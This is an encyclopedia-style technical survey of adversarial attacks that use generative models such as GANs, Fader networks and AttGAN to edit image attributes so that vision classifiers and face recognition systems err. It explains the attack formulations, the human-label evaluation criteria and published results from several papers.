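# Adversarial attacks that edit image attributes with generative models

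## What counts as an adversarial attribute edit

An adversarial attribute edit changes a property of an image that people can name, such as the hair colour of a face or the wetness of a road, so that a computer vision model produces a wrong output. People may well notice the change, but they accept it and would still say the picture shows the same person or kind of object. The attacker usually makes the change with a generative model, a neural network that produces realistic images, and uses an optimization procedure to choose which attributes to change and by how much. The idea grew out of older work on perturbations too small to see, and most of its vocabulary comes from that work.

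### From small perturbations to visible changes

A classifier takes an image $x$, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Its answer, $f(x)$, is the class with the highest score. In 2013 two research groups independently found that gradients give an attacker an efficient way to spoil that answer, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) recounts in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The gradient shows how the score of the correct class would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The attacker nudges every pixel in the harmful direction and keeps the total nudge $\delta$ small:

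$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The Lp norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change $\delta$. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common L∞ limit is 4/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A limit on the norm of the perturbation substitutes for human judgement. If no pixel has visibly changed, the true label cannot have changed either, so nobody needs to check it. The limit also defines which perturbations to defend against, so defenders can train a model on images perturbed within it, or prove that no perturbation within it changes the model's prediction.

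Dyeing someone's hair blond in an image exceeds the norm limit. A dark pixel might rise from 30 to 190, a change of 160 where the limit is 4, and similar changes occur across a large part of the picture. Raising $\varepsilon$ does not help, because a limit high enough to allow blond hair would also allow pasting in a different face, so the norm is unsuitable for defining this kind of edit.

An edit can be visible and still count as adversarial. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) defines adversarial examples by the mistakes they cause and calls it a common misunderstanding that they must be imperceptible. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, went further and proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that unambiguously showed either a bird or a bicycle. *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial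 Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (2023) formalizes this idea with an oracle, in practice people, that supplies the true label of every natural-looking image. The classifier errs when it disagrees with the oracle, and small-norm examples become a special case.

Without a norm bound, someone has to establish the true label of each edited image, because the size of the change no longer indicates whether the original label still applies.

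### The generator and the optimization problem

An attribute-conditioned generator $G(x,a)$ makes the edit. It takes an image $x$ and a short list of attribute values $a$ and returns the image with those attributes. One entry of $a$ might control facial hair, with zero or a negative value for a clean-shaven face and a positive value for a beard. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) require such a generator to reproduce everything in the image that is not being edited, and to change each attribute while disturbing the rest as little as possible. Real generators only partly meet the second requirement, because attributes that occur together in the training photographs tend to change together (entanglement).

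The attacker's problem is then to choose $a$ so that the target model errs while the picture stays faithful to the original:

$$\min_a\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(G(x,a)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(G(x,a),x\big)$$

The first term falls as the target model comes closer to a wrong answer. The second measures how far the edited image has strayed from $x$ in ways the edit did not call for, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares. A usual choice for the first term, which Joshi and colleagues adapted from a well-known pixel attack by Carlini and Wagner, is the margin between the score $s_c$ of the correct class and the best score of any other class:

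$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max\Big(0,\; s_c-\max_{t\neq c}s_t\Big)$$

If the correct class scores 3.1 and the next-highest class scores 1.4, the loss is 1.7. It reaches zero once the two scores are equal. At each step, the attacker edits the image with the current attribute values $a$, passes it to the target model and computes the loss. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the target model and the generator, and uses the gradient to adjust $a$ slightly. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

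Papers differ most in how they handle $D$. Joshi and colleagues leave it out and trust the generator to produce only sensible variants of the input. Other attacks penalise large changes or limit how far the attributes can move. Papers also differ in what they search over. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) edits 17 attributes in colour photographs of 112 by 112 pixels. A search over those attributes alone has 17 numbers to vary, compared with 37,632 for a pixel attack on the same photographs. Because this leaves so little room, many attackers search over the generator's latent code or its internal features instead. The problem keeps the same form, with the code in place of $a$.

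Attacks in this literature use three families of generator. The first is the encoder-decoder, in which an encoder turns the image $x$ into a latent code and a decoder turns that code, together with the attribute values $a$, back into an image. During training, the decoder receives the photograph's true attributes, and the loss penalises any difference between the output and the photograph. To edit the image, an attacker keeps the code and changes the attributes. This works only if the code does not already contain the attribute being edited, such as hair colour. Otherwise the decoder can ignore $a$, and designs differ mainly in how they prevent this. The code also loses some detail, so the rebuilt face differs slightly from the original even when the attributes are unchanged.

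A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. "Adversarial" refers to this competition, not to attacks. The generator turns a latent code, often just random numbers, into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to make that harder. After enough rounds, the generated images look real. But this training doesn't tie an image to a particular photograph, because the discriminator penalises unrealistic faces but not realistic faces of somebody else. Editing a given photograph therefore needs an extra step. Some GANs take the photograph and the wanted attributes as input and train with an added penalty for failing to recover the original. With other GANs, the attacker first finds the latent code that reproduces the photograph, which is called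 inversion, and then changes that code.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes random noise into photographs at many strengths, from faint grain to pure static, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, one starts from static and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, while a text prompt or attribute label steers each step. To edit a photograph, one starts from a noised version of it,

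$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. Little noise preserves the face and leaves little room for change; a lot of noise does the reverse. Diffusion models have their own form of inversion too, which computes the particular noise from which the model would return the photograph. Since a single edit takes many passes through the network, an attacker who wants gradients has to send them back through all of those passes or find a shortcut.

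The families overlap. The GAN that Qiu and colleagues used contains an encoder and a decoder, and many diffusion models work on the compressed codes of an encoder-decoder instead of pixels.

### Three conditions for a genuine error

Brown and colleagues' contest and a later competition described such images, known as unrestricted adversarial examples, only informally. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing these images on people, gives a definition that an experimenter can check. It starts with an image $x$ that has exactly one correct label $c$ and that the model classifies correctly, so $f(x)=c$. A transformation without a norm bound on the pixels turns $x$ into $x'$; for an attribute edit, $x'=G(x,a)$. Let $h(x)$ be the label that human annotators most often give to $x$, and let $R_H(x)$ be a person's rating of how real or modified the image looks. The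 image $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions.

1. People's most common label is unchanged: $h(x')=h(x)$.
2. The model errs: $f(x')\neq h(x')$.
3. The edited image looks no more altered than a real one, within a tolerance $\Delta>0$: $\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big|\le\Delta$, where $x$ comes from the source collection of images.

Without the opening assumptions, an attacker could report a success by submitting an unedited image that the model already got wrong, or by editing a picture of two objects so that the model switches from one valid label to the other.

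For the third condition, Fazlija and colleagues had people rate images on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and they set $\Delta$ at 0.2. All six attacks in their study failed this test. The raters judge each image without the original beside it, so an edit that turns a brunette blonde can pass if the result looks like a real photograph of a blonde. The standard is the source collection, so an edit of a grainy old picture only needs to look like other grainy old pictures.

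The definition is loose in three ways. The first condition uses the most common label, so an image on which five annotators split three to two still passes, although Brown and colleagues would presumably have discarded it as ambiguous. The third condition compares averages over an attack's whole output, so an attack can meet it even if a few of its images are botched. None of the three conditions requires an edit to be faithful to the original image, so an edit can keep the label while changing nearly everything else, for example by replacing a green lizard with a different green lizard on a different branch.

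That gap matters a great deal for faces, because the label is the person's identity and a different face means a different label. Annotators also can't name a stranger, so the first condition has to be tested by asking them whether two photographs show the same person.

Many papers test only the second condition. Joshi and colleagues define success as $f(G(x,a))\neq f(x)$, which compares the model with itself and involves no human label for the edited image. Qiu and colleagues picked attributes that they took to preserve identity, and in their user study they asked which of two images looked more reasonable. That bears on the third condition. It does not establish that the person is still the same. On appearance, Fazlija and colleagues sort sixteen attack papers: three have no evaluation of image quality, six rely on automated measures that predict human perception poorly, and seven asked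 human raters, though in their view none of the seven did so rigorously enough. (One of the first three is a 2018 attack by Hosseini and Poovendran that shifts an image's hue and saturation. Some papers call it SemanticAdv as well, but here that name always means the attack of Qiu and colleagues.)

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) is an early exception on labels, because five crowd workers labeled each image. The images were generated from scratch, so they fall outside the SCOOTER definition, as there is no original to compare them with. On images from a model of celebrity faces, all five workers agreed about 55% of the time.

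Counting edits that change what a picture shows can inflate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker edits 100 photographs of wolves that a classifier gets right, aiming for the answer "husky", and the classifier gives that answer for 80 of the edited pictures. The success rate is 80%. If people also see huskies in 25 of those 80, the classifier is right about those 25 and wrong about only 55, so nearly a third of the reported successes are correct answers. The success rate also leaves out any mistakes among the other 20 pictures where people see a husky but the classifier still answers "wolf".

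Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Qiu and colleagues attacked a 101-layer face recognition network with 17 edits of each face, one per attribute. At a strict setting of the network, the attack succeeded on 100% of faces if at least one of the 17 edits had to work, and on 19.8% if all of them had to. The average success rate for single edits was 76.6%.

### What the attacker knows and wants

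The attacker owns the generator and can always compute gradients through it, but access to the target model varies. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's gradients and can run the optimization exactly as described above. NIST uses the term more broadly, for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. White-box access is rare outside a laboratory, but studying it shows how a model performs in the worst case.

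A query attack needs only the ability to submit images and see the output. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by trying small changes and watching the scores move. If it returns only the final answer, the attacker has to feel along the boundary where the answer flips. Attribute edits suit this setting rather well, at least on paper. Nudging each of 17 attributes up and down takes 34 queries for one gradient estimate, and the same exercise over 37,632 pixel values takes 75,264. (Cleverer pixel methods avoid that brute force, and NIST puts recent ones at typically under 1,000 queries in all.)

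In a transfer attack, the attacker can optimize the edit on a substitute model, without querying the target, and then try the edited image on the target. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In face recognition these are called dodging, where the system fails to match a face to its owner, and impersonation, where it matches the face to a chosen other person. An early physical attack by Sharif and colleagues could do either with a printed pair of eyeglass frames. NIST reports that, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The wigs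 changed an attribute, but they weren't chosen by optimization, so the case falls outside the term as used here.

Whether an impersonation succeeds depends on a threshold, $\kappa$. A face verification system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and declares a match if the distance between two embeddings is below $\kappa$. The operator sets $\kappa$ by deciding how many false matches to tolerate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes running the system on many pairs of photographs of different people, of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity, and counting the share that match, which is called the false positive rate or false match rate. With 100,000 such pairs, a rate of 1 in 1,000 puts the threshold at about the 100th smallest distance, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 puts it at about the 10th smallest.

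For the 101-layer network, Qiu and colleagues found thresholds of 1.244 at the first rate and 0.597 at the second. The stricter setting costs something in ordinary use, since more genuine pairs fail to match; the network's overall accuracy fell from 98.8% to 92.8%. In an impersonation the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max\big\{\kappa,\; d(x',x_{\text{target}})\big\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of the edited face and of the person to be impersonated. The loss stops falling once the distance reaches $\kappa$. Dodging works the other way, by pushing the edited face more than $\kappa$ away from other photographs of the same person. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. And if an edit drifts so far that people, too, would take the face for the target's, the match is no error at all.

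NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. That rate covers strangers who present their own faces, and NIST warns that it does not account for active impersonation, so it does not limit the chance that an optimized edit gets through. The match threshold does affect how hard the attacker has to work. Qiu and colleagues optimized edits on the 101-layer network and tested them on a 50-layer one set to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. When they stopped optimizing at the threshold for that same rate on the first network, 10.8% of the edits got through on the second. Continuing to the threshold for 1 in 10,000 raised the share to 86.2%, but it fell to 0.5% when the second network also used the stricter threshold.

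## First searches in the latent space of generators (2017–2018)

The earliest of these attacks used GANs that took a latent code, sometimes with a class label, but no attribute values $a$. They searched for latent codes whose images a classifier got wrong.

### Sampling around a given image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, set out to alter a particular image, which takes inversion. They trained a separate network, the inverter $I$, to find the latent code:

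$$\min_I\;\mathbb{E}_x\|G(I(x))-x\|+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\|z-I(G(z))\|$$

The left-hand term penalises differences between an image and its reconstruction. The right-hand term takes a random code, generates an image from it, and penalises the inverter if it returns a different code. This keeps the inverter's codes within the range that the generator saw in training. The attack then looks for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

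$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_z\|z-I(x)\|\ \text{ such that }\ f(G(z))\neq f(x)$$

The search draws 5,000 random codes within a distance of 0.01 from $I(x)$, generates an image from each and submits them all to the classifier. If none changes the classifier's prediction, it draws another 5,000 codes at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and continues outwards in the same way. Once some codes do change the prediction, it returns the one closest to $I(x)$. The search doesn't use gradients, so it works even on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which are built from decision trees. But a search that ended at a distance of 1.61, the average for one of the target models, would need about 805,000 queries at these settings. A second version, which starts with a wide radius and repeatedly narrows it, runs about four times faster.

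Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, classify it as a 3. They also attacked a rather weak classifier (71.3% accuracy) that sorted small colour photographs into churches and towers. The search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and, in one picture of a church, turned a tree into a tower. "Tower" may well be a correct label for that edited picture, since it now contains one.

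The method assumes that a small change to the latent code keeps the image's class the same. Its inventors acknowledge this assumption, and they saw images change class when the change was large. But the search moves outwards until the classifier's answer changes. Against a perfect classifier, it would continue until a 5 had really become a 3, and would then return that 3 as an adversarial example.

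On 78% of the digits tested, fooling LeNet (98.7% accuracy) took a larger change than fooling a five-tree random forest (90.5% accuracy). Across 80 classifiers, the average change needed rose with accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues propose it as a measure of robustness that needs no labelled data. In a pilot study, people said that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. They were not asked which digit they saw, so the study can't show how many images had changed class.

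Faithfulness to the original image is also a problem. The search begins at the reconstruction $G(I(x))$, and if that reconstruction is poor enough to change the classifier's prediction, the attack succeeds without editing anything.

### Generating a misclassified image from scratch

The attack in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* generates images without starting from an original. It uses an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator $g(z,y)$ takes a random code $z$ and a class label $y$. During training, an auxiliary classifier $c$ learns to classify real and generated images, and the generator's loss falls when $c$ assigns its images to class $y$. After training, $g(z,7)$ should produce a seven for any $z$.

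The attacker picks a source class $y_s$, which people should see, and a target class $y_t$, which the target model should answer. The program draws a random starting code $z^0$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{near}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{class}}$$

with

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log f\big(y_t\mid g(z,y_s)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{near}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\}$$

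$$L_{\text{class}}=-\log c\big(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)\big)$$

Here $f(y\mid x)$ and $c(y\mid x)$ are the confidences that the target model and the auxiliary classifier give to label $y$, and $m$ is the number of entries in the code.

$L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the target model becomes more confident in the wrong class. $L_{\text{near}}$ penalises each entry of the code only for movement beyond $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an entry that moves from 0.50 to 0.58 adds nothing to the sum, and one that moves from 0.50 to 0.85 adds 0.25. This term is meant to keep the results varied rather than faithful, because without it every search for a given class might end at the same image.

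$L_{\text{class}}$ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the source class. The term helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesize. They set its weight $\lambda_2$ to 100 on two datasets but to 0 in every MNIST experiment, which turned the term off. On MNIST, then, only the label input and the closeness to a random start kept images looking like the source digit.

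The attack can also add noise to the generated image, $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau)$, where $\tau$ holds one adjustable number per pixel value and $\tanh$ keeps each between −1 and 1. The optimization then adjusts $z$ and $\tau$ together. The limit $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$ was 0.03 on two datasets but 0.3 on MNIST, close to the pixel perturbations of 0.31 that the same paper uses to illustrate MNIST images that look obviously altered.

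If the target model still classifies the image correctly after 100 to 500 steps, the program restarts from a new random code until it succeeds. Every image in the results therefore fools the target model. Song and colleagues report the success rate as the share of those images that most crowd workers assigned to the source class. This is stricter than counting the model's errors alone, but it leaves out how many searches failed.

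They first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which prove a limit on how often small perturbations can succeed. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the limits were 35.0% of training images for one network and 5.8% for the other. The generated images fooled the networks 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. The proofs still hold because they cover only small changes to given images, and the generated images were new. Images of the digit 1 succeeded much less often than images of other digits, at 48.3% and 57.3%.

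The remaining target models were adversarially trained, meaning that their training included perturbed images. Besides MNIST, these experiments used SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the target model had to classify by gender. Song and colleagues chose these tasks because crowd workers could answer them with little ambiguity.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of a pixel attack | Success of the latent search | Success with added noise |
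|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (gender) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The pixel attack's figures are only a reference point. The attack had to stay within a small norm limit and its failures were counted, whereas the latent search could be restarted without limit. But the latent search had to produce a particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer counted as a success for the pixel attack. The comparison still shows that training on small perturbations gave these networks little protection against generated images.

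The images transferred less well to other networks. Song and colleagues tested five other networks on the human-confirmed MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained network. Without added noise, these networks classified 77.1% to 95.1% of the images correctly. The highest score came from a network of the same design with ordinary training, so most of the adversarially trained network's mistakes were peculiar to it. With added noise, the range fell to 63.0% to 84.9%.

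### Fine-tuning the generator

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) changed the generator's weights instead of searching for its input. They continued training a pretrained GAN with an extra loss, the margin by which the target model favours the intended class, so that the generator would produce misclassified images from ordinary random codes.

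Adding this loss to the ordinary GAN loss didn't work. When Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN on both from scratch, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that made the images more adversarial also made them less realistic. Starting from a GAN that already produced realistic images reduced the conflict. They also multiplied the two losses instead of adding them, after passing each through

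$$s(l)=\begin{cases}1+e^{l}&\text{if } l\le 0\\ 2+l&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At a margin of 3, when the model is still firmly right, $s$ is 5. It falls to 2 at a margin of zero and to 1.05 at −3. Once an image fools the model, fooling it more strongly therefore gains almost nothing, and training can go back to improving realism. Training uses the combined loss in only a fraction of steps, called the attack rate, and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest. The attack rate was 0.1 in the main MNIST experiments.

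On the more strongly certified of the two networks that Song and colleagues had attacked, 80% of the fine-tuned generator's misclassified images still showed the intended digit, compared with 88.8% for the latent search. The fine-tuned generator produces each image in a single pass, which Dunn and colleagues report is 400 to 2,000 times faster, not counting the time spent on fine-tuning.

The two attacks differ more once the defender responds. Adversarial training on images from the latent search soon stopped that attack, because its generator stays fixed and the classifier can learn the region it covers. They then gave the defender 80,000 images from a fine-tuned generator, retrained the classifier to almost 100% accuracy on them, and fine-tuned the original generator afresh. The new generator's images fooled the retrained classifier more than 80% of the time, and fine-tuning was still succeeding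 30 rounds later. But the attack rate in these rounds was 0.4, a setting that favours success over realism, and the human labelling did not cover them, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct.

The method also extended to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After 40 steps of fine-tuning, BigGAN, then the leading generator for ImageNet, produced images that fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time. Getting the classifier to choose a specific wrong class was harder, and about 100 steps achieved this for just over 10% of images. Inception Score, an automated measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12.

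### A contest with human judges

The contest proposed by Brown and colleagues made human agreement part of the rules. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers get its code and weights. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) lists what attackers may submit, including photographs, 3D renderings, composites and novel images from a generative model.

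At least three people check each image, and all of them must be certain that it contains one of the two objects and not the other. The object must fill at least half the picture, with nothing cut off or hidden, and it can't be a toy or a drawing. A single confident wrong answer on an image that passes these checks breaks the defence. Defenders may abstain on any image an attacker submits, but must get 80% of a private set of clean images right. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half of the prize pool.

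These rules exclude the doubtful successes in the work above, such as the church with a new tower. The drawback is that the task, telling a bird from a bicycle, is very easy. Brown and colleagues chose it partly because people can do it reliably for almost any picture.

The contest began with a warm-up round of three fixed attacks, two that perturb pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a classifier that scored 100% against all three. The contest's project page still describes the organisers as verifying that entry and preparing to launch the full contest, the only stage open to generated images.

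### Codes without names

Researchers still search the latent space of fixed generators. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves latent codes, while Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, build a statistical model of where the adversarial codes lie. With 650 queries per pair of classes, ATLAS succeeded at least once for all 20 pairs on adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Random sampling succeeded for 85% of the CIFAR-10 pairs. Both figures are based on treating the class given to the generator as the true label.

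*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this assumption is risky. They ran a similar search and had two people label each misclassified image. With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger of two step sizes, the search fooled the classifier from all 69 starting images. The two people agreed that 22 of the results showed a recognisable object, but only 5 of those still belonged to the intended class. On MNIST, 42 out of 96 kept the intended digit. With steps a tenth of the size, the MNIST search fooled the classifier from only 8 of 99 starting images, but a larger share of the results, 5 of the 8, kept the intended digit.

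Distance in latent space is therefore a poor guide to whether an image keeps its label. The latent codes also have no entry for eyeglasses or hair colour, so an attacker can't change one attribute and keep the rest of the picture the same. The methods of Song and Dunn don't start from a given picture. Their gender attack produces a misclassified face that belongs to no real person, so it can't be used to test whether a recognition system still recognises a particular person after a change of hair colour. That test requires a real photograph and a control for each attribute. The next attackers got both by using Fader networks, a type of encoder-decoder.

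## Optimizing attribute controls in Fader networks and AttGAN (2019)

Joshi and colleagues edited real photographs one attribute at a time using Fader networks and AttGAN, two face editors that other researchers had built for purposes other than attacks. Both are encoder-decoders, but they use different methods to make the attribute controls work without changing the rest of the face.

### Removing attributes from the latent code

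Face datasets label whether a person is wearing glasses, but they rarely include two photographs of the same person that differ only in the glasses. A face-editing network can therefore be trained only to reconstruct photographs, which the decoder can learn to do while ignoring the attribute controls.

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, solved this with a latent discriminator, an extra network that receives only the latent code $z$ and tries to predict the attributes from it. The encoder trains against it. For a photograph $x$ with attributes $a$, each 0 or 1, the encoder and decoder together minimise

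$$L_{\text{Fader}}=\|\mathrm{Dec}(z,a)-x\|_2^2-\lambda_E\log P(1-a\mid z),\qquad z=\mathrm{Enc}(x)$$

where $P(1-a\mid z)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the opposite of the true attributes. If a face wears glasses and the discriminator is 90% sure of it, the right-hand term adds $2.3\lambda_E$ to the loss. At 50% it adds only $0.69\lambda_E$. Since the discriminator keeps learning as well, misleading it works only briefly, and the stable outcome is a code with no trace of the glasses. The decoder then needs $a$ to get them right.

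A large $\lambda_E$ removes too much information and blurs the image, while a small one gives the controls little effect. Lample and colleagues raised $\lambda_E$ from 0 to 0.0001 over 500,000 training steps. After training, the controls also accept values other than 0 and 1, like the faders on a mixing desk.

Crowd workers judged whether images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels were real or generated. They accepted about 90% of unedited photographs as real, compared with 79.0% of faces edited to open or close the mouth, 45.3% of those edited to add or remove glasses, and 31.4% of those edited to add or remove a smile. Lample and colleagues did not test whether the edited faces still showed the same people. They argued that their reconstructions were very accurate and that they had not noticed any change of identity. But a reconstruction leaves the attributes unchanged, so its accuracy is weak evidence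 that an edit preserves identity.

### Checking the edited image instead

He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), in *AttGAN*, objected that the latent discriminator removes too much. Attributes are bound up with the rest of a face, so a code with no trace of them loses other details too, and they blame this for the blurry eyeglasses in Fader images. AttGAN puts no such constraint on the code. In training, it edits each photograph to a different set of attributes $b$ and minimises

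$$L_{\text{AttGAN}}=100\,\|x-G(x,a)\|_1+10\,L_{\text{cls}}\big(G(x,b),b\big)+L_{\text{real}}\big(G(x,b)\big)$$

The reconstruction loss, which has a weight of 100, penalises any difference between the photograph and its reconstruction with the original attributes. $L_{\text{cls}}$ comes from an attribute classifier trained on real photographs and falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the edited face has the attributes $b$. $L_{\text{real}}$ comes from an ordinary GAN discriminator and falls as the edited face looks more real.

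He and colleagues removed each part in turn. Without the attribute classifier, the network returned the photograph unedited. Without the reconstruction loss, the attributes were correct but the faces no longer looked like the same people. Without the discriminator, the network hardly edited anything, yet its output was still classified as having the requested attributes, apparently because of faint noise in the image. He and colleagues liken this to an adversarial attack produced accidentally by the training.

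The reconstruction loss applies only to images with their original attributes, so training never directly compares an edited face with the original. He et al. suggest that reconstructing a face and editing it are similar enough for the network to preserve the same details in both.

### The attack

Joshi and colleagues send the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner margin loss back through the classifier and the editor, and adjust only the attribute vector $a$. In each round, Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, moves each control by roughly 0.01. The attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. (The published formula has the two scores in the wrong order, which would make the loss zero while the classifier was still right. This looks like a misprint.)

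In a Fader network, each control $a_i$ enters the decoder as the pair $(1-a_i,\,a_i)$, and Joshi and colleagues let $a_i$ range from −3 to 3. The decoder was trained only on the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a setting like (−2, 3) is far outside its training values. For AttGAN, they kept the controls between −1 and 1 and locked those that the attack didn't use. The lock matters because gender is one of AttGAN's 13 attributes and the target model was a gender classifier.

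The Fader attack had three versions. The single-attribute version used networks that Lample and colleagues had already trained, each with one control. The multi-attribute version used three newly trained networks with three controls each. Training them was difficult, partly because facial attributes are so strongly linked, and it often ended in mode collapse, where a generator produces much the same output whatever its input. The cascaded version avoided new training by chaining single-attribute networks, each editing the previous one's output, and the attack optimized all their controls together. Every network in the chain lost some detail, so the final images were less sharp.

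### Results on a gender classifier

The target was a small classifier with three convolutional layers that labeled CelebA photographs as male or female. The main text reports 99.7% accuracy on the test set, but the supplement gives 95.6%. Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen test photographs and measured how many the classifier still labeled correctly. For comparison, they tried ten random settings of the attribute controls on each photograph and kept the one with the highest classification loss.

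| Generator | Attributes | Accuracy after optimization | Accuracy after worst of 10 random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Fader | eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Single Fader | age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Single Fader | nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-attribute Fader | eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Multi-attribute Fader | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Multi-attribute Fader | eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
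| Fader cascade | eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Fader cascade | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

In Joshi and colleagues' table, attacks that use three controls in one Fader network are always stronger than attacks that use one. They later write that single-attribute attacks are more powerful than multi-attribute ones, but then explain why extra controls should make an attack stronger. That explanation agrees with the table, so they probably swapped the two terms by mistake.

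The cascades fit the pattern less well. The nose-shape network alone lowered accuracy to 14%, but the two cascades that included it, each with two more controls, lowered it only to 18% and 20%. Optimizing through three networks may be harder than through one.

The optimizer failed in the five-attribute AttGAN attack. It left the classifier 70.4% accurate, while ten random guesses reduced accuracy to 32.8%, so the gradient search missed many successful edits. Joshi and colleagues credit the eyebrow control, the sixth attribute, for the drop in accuracy from 70.4% to 39.4%. But random guessing became slightly less effective when that control was added, and even with six attributes the optimizer beat random guessing by only one percentage point, or five photographs. The 70.4% therefore reflects the weakness of the search more than the classifier's robustness to AttGAN's edits.

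For the Fader networks, random guessing usually failed to fool the classifier. This supports the attack, because it suggests that the classifier could tolerate the blur and other small losses from the editor, and that the chosen attribute values caused the errors. However, the gap between random guessing and optimization is puzzlingly large for the single controls, because ten random values should hit any sizeable range of settings that fool the classifier. If both searches covered the same range, the nose-shape figures imply that such settings typically take up about 1% of it, which is surprisingly little for a control that changes a nose gradually. Drawing the random values from a narrower range would also explain the gap.

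The most successful attacks used Fader networks, whose images were less sharp and realistic than AttGAN's. These attacks also had the wider range of control values. He et al. had already found that Fader networks with several controls gave blurry results, and Qiu et al. noticed blur and artefacts in the images from this attack.

Joshi and colleagues repeated the Fader experiments on a classifier that sorted faces into young and old, with gender replacing age among the controls. This classifier was more robust, with an accuracy of 70% after the eyeglasses attack, 61% after the gender attack and 48% after the nose-shape attack. The networks with three controls reduced its accuracy to between 7% and 28%, and the cascades reduced it to between 30% and 42%.

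### The comparison with pixel attacks

To compare attribute edits with pixel perturbations, Joshi and colleagues set the L∞ limit for the pixel attacks to 1.74, the largest change that their multi-attribute edits made to any pixel value. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this limit is 87% of the full range. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, it is about 222, compared with the common limit of 4.

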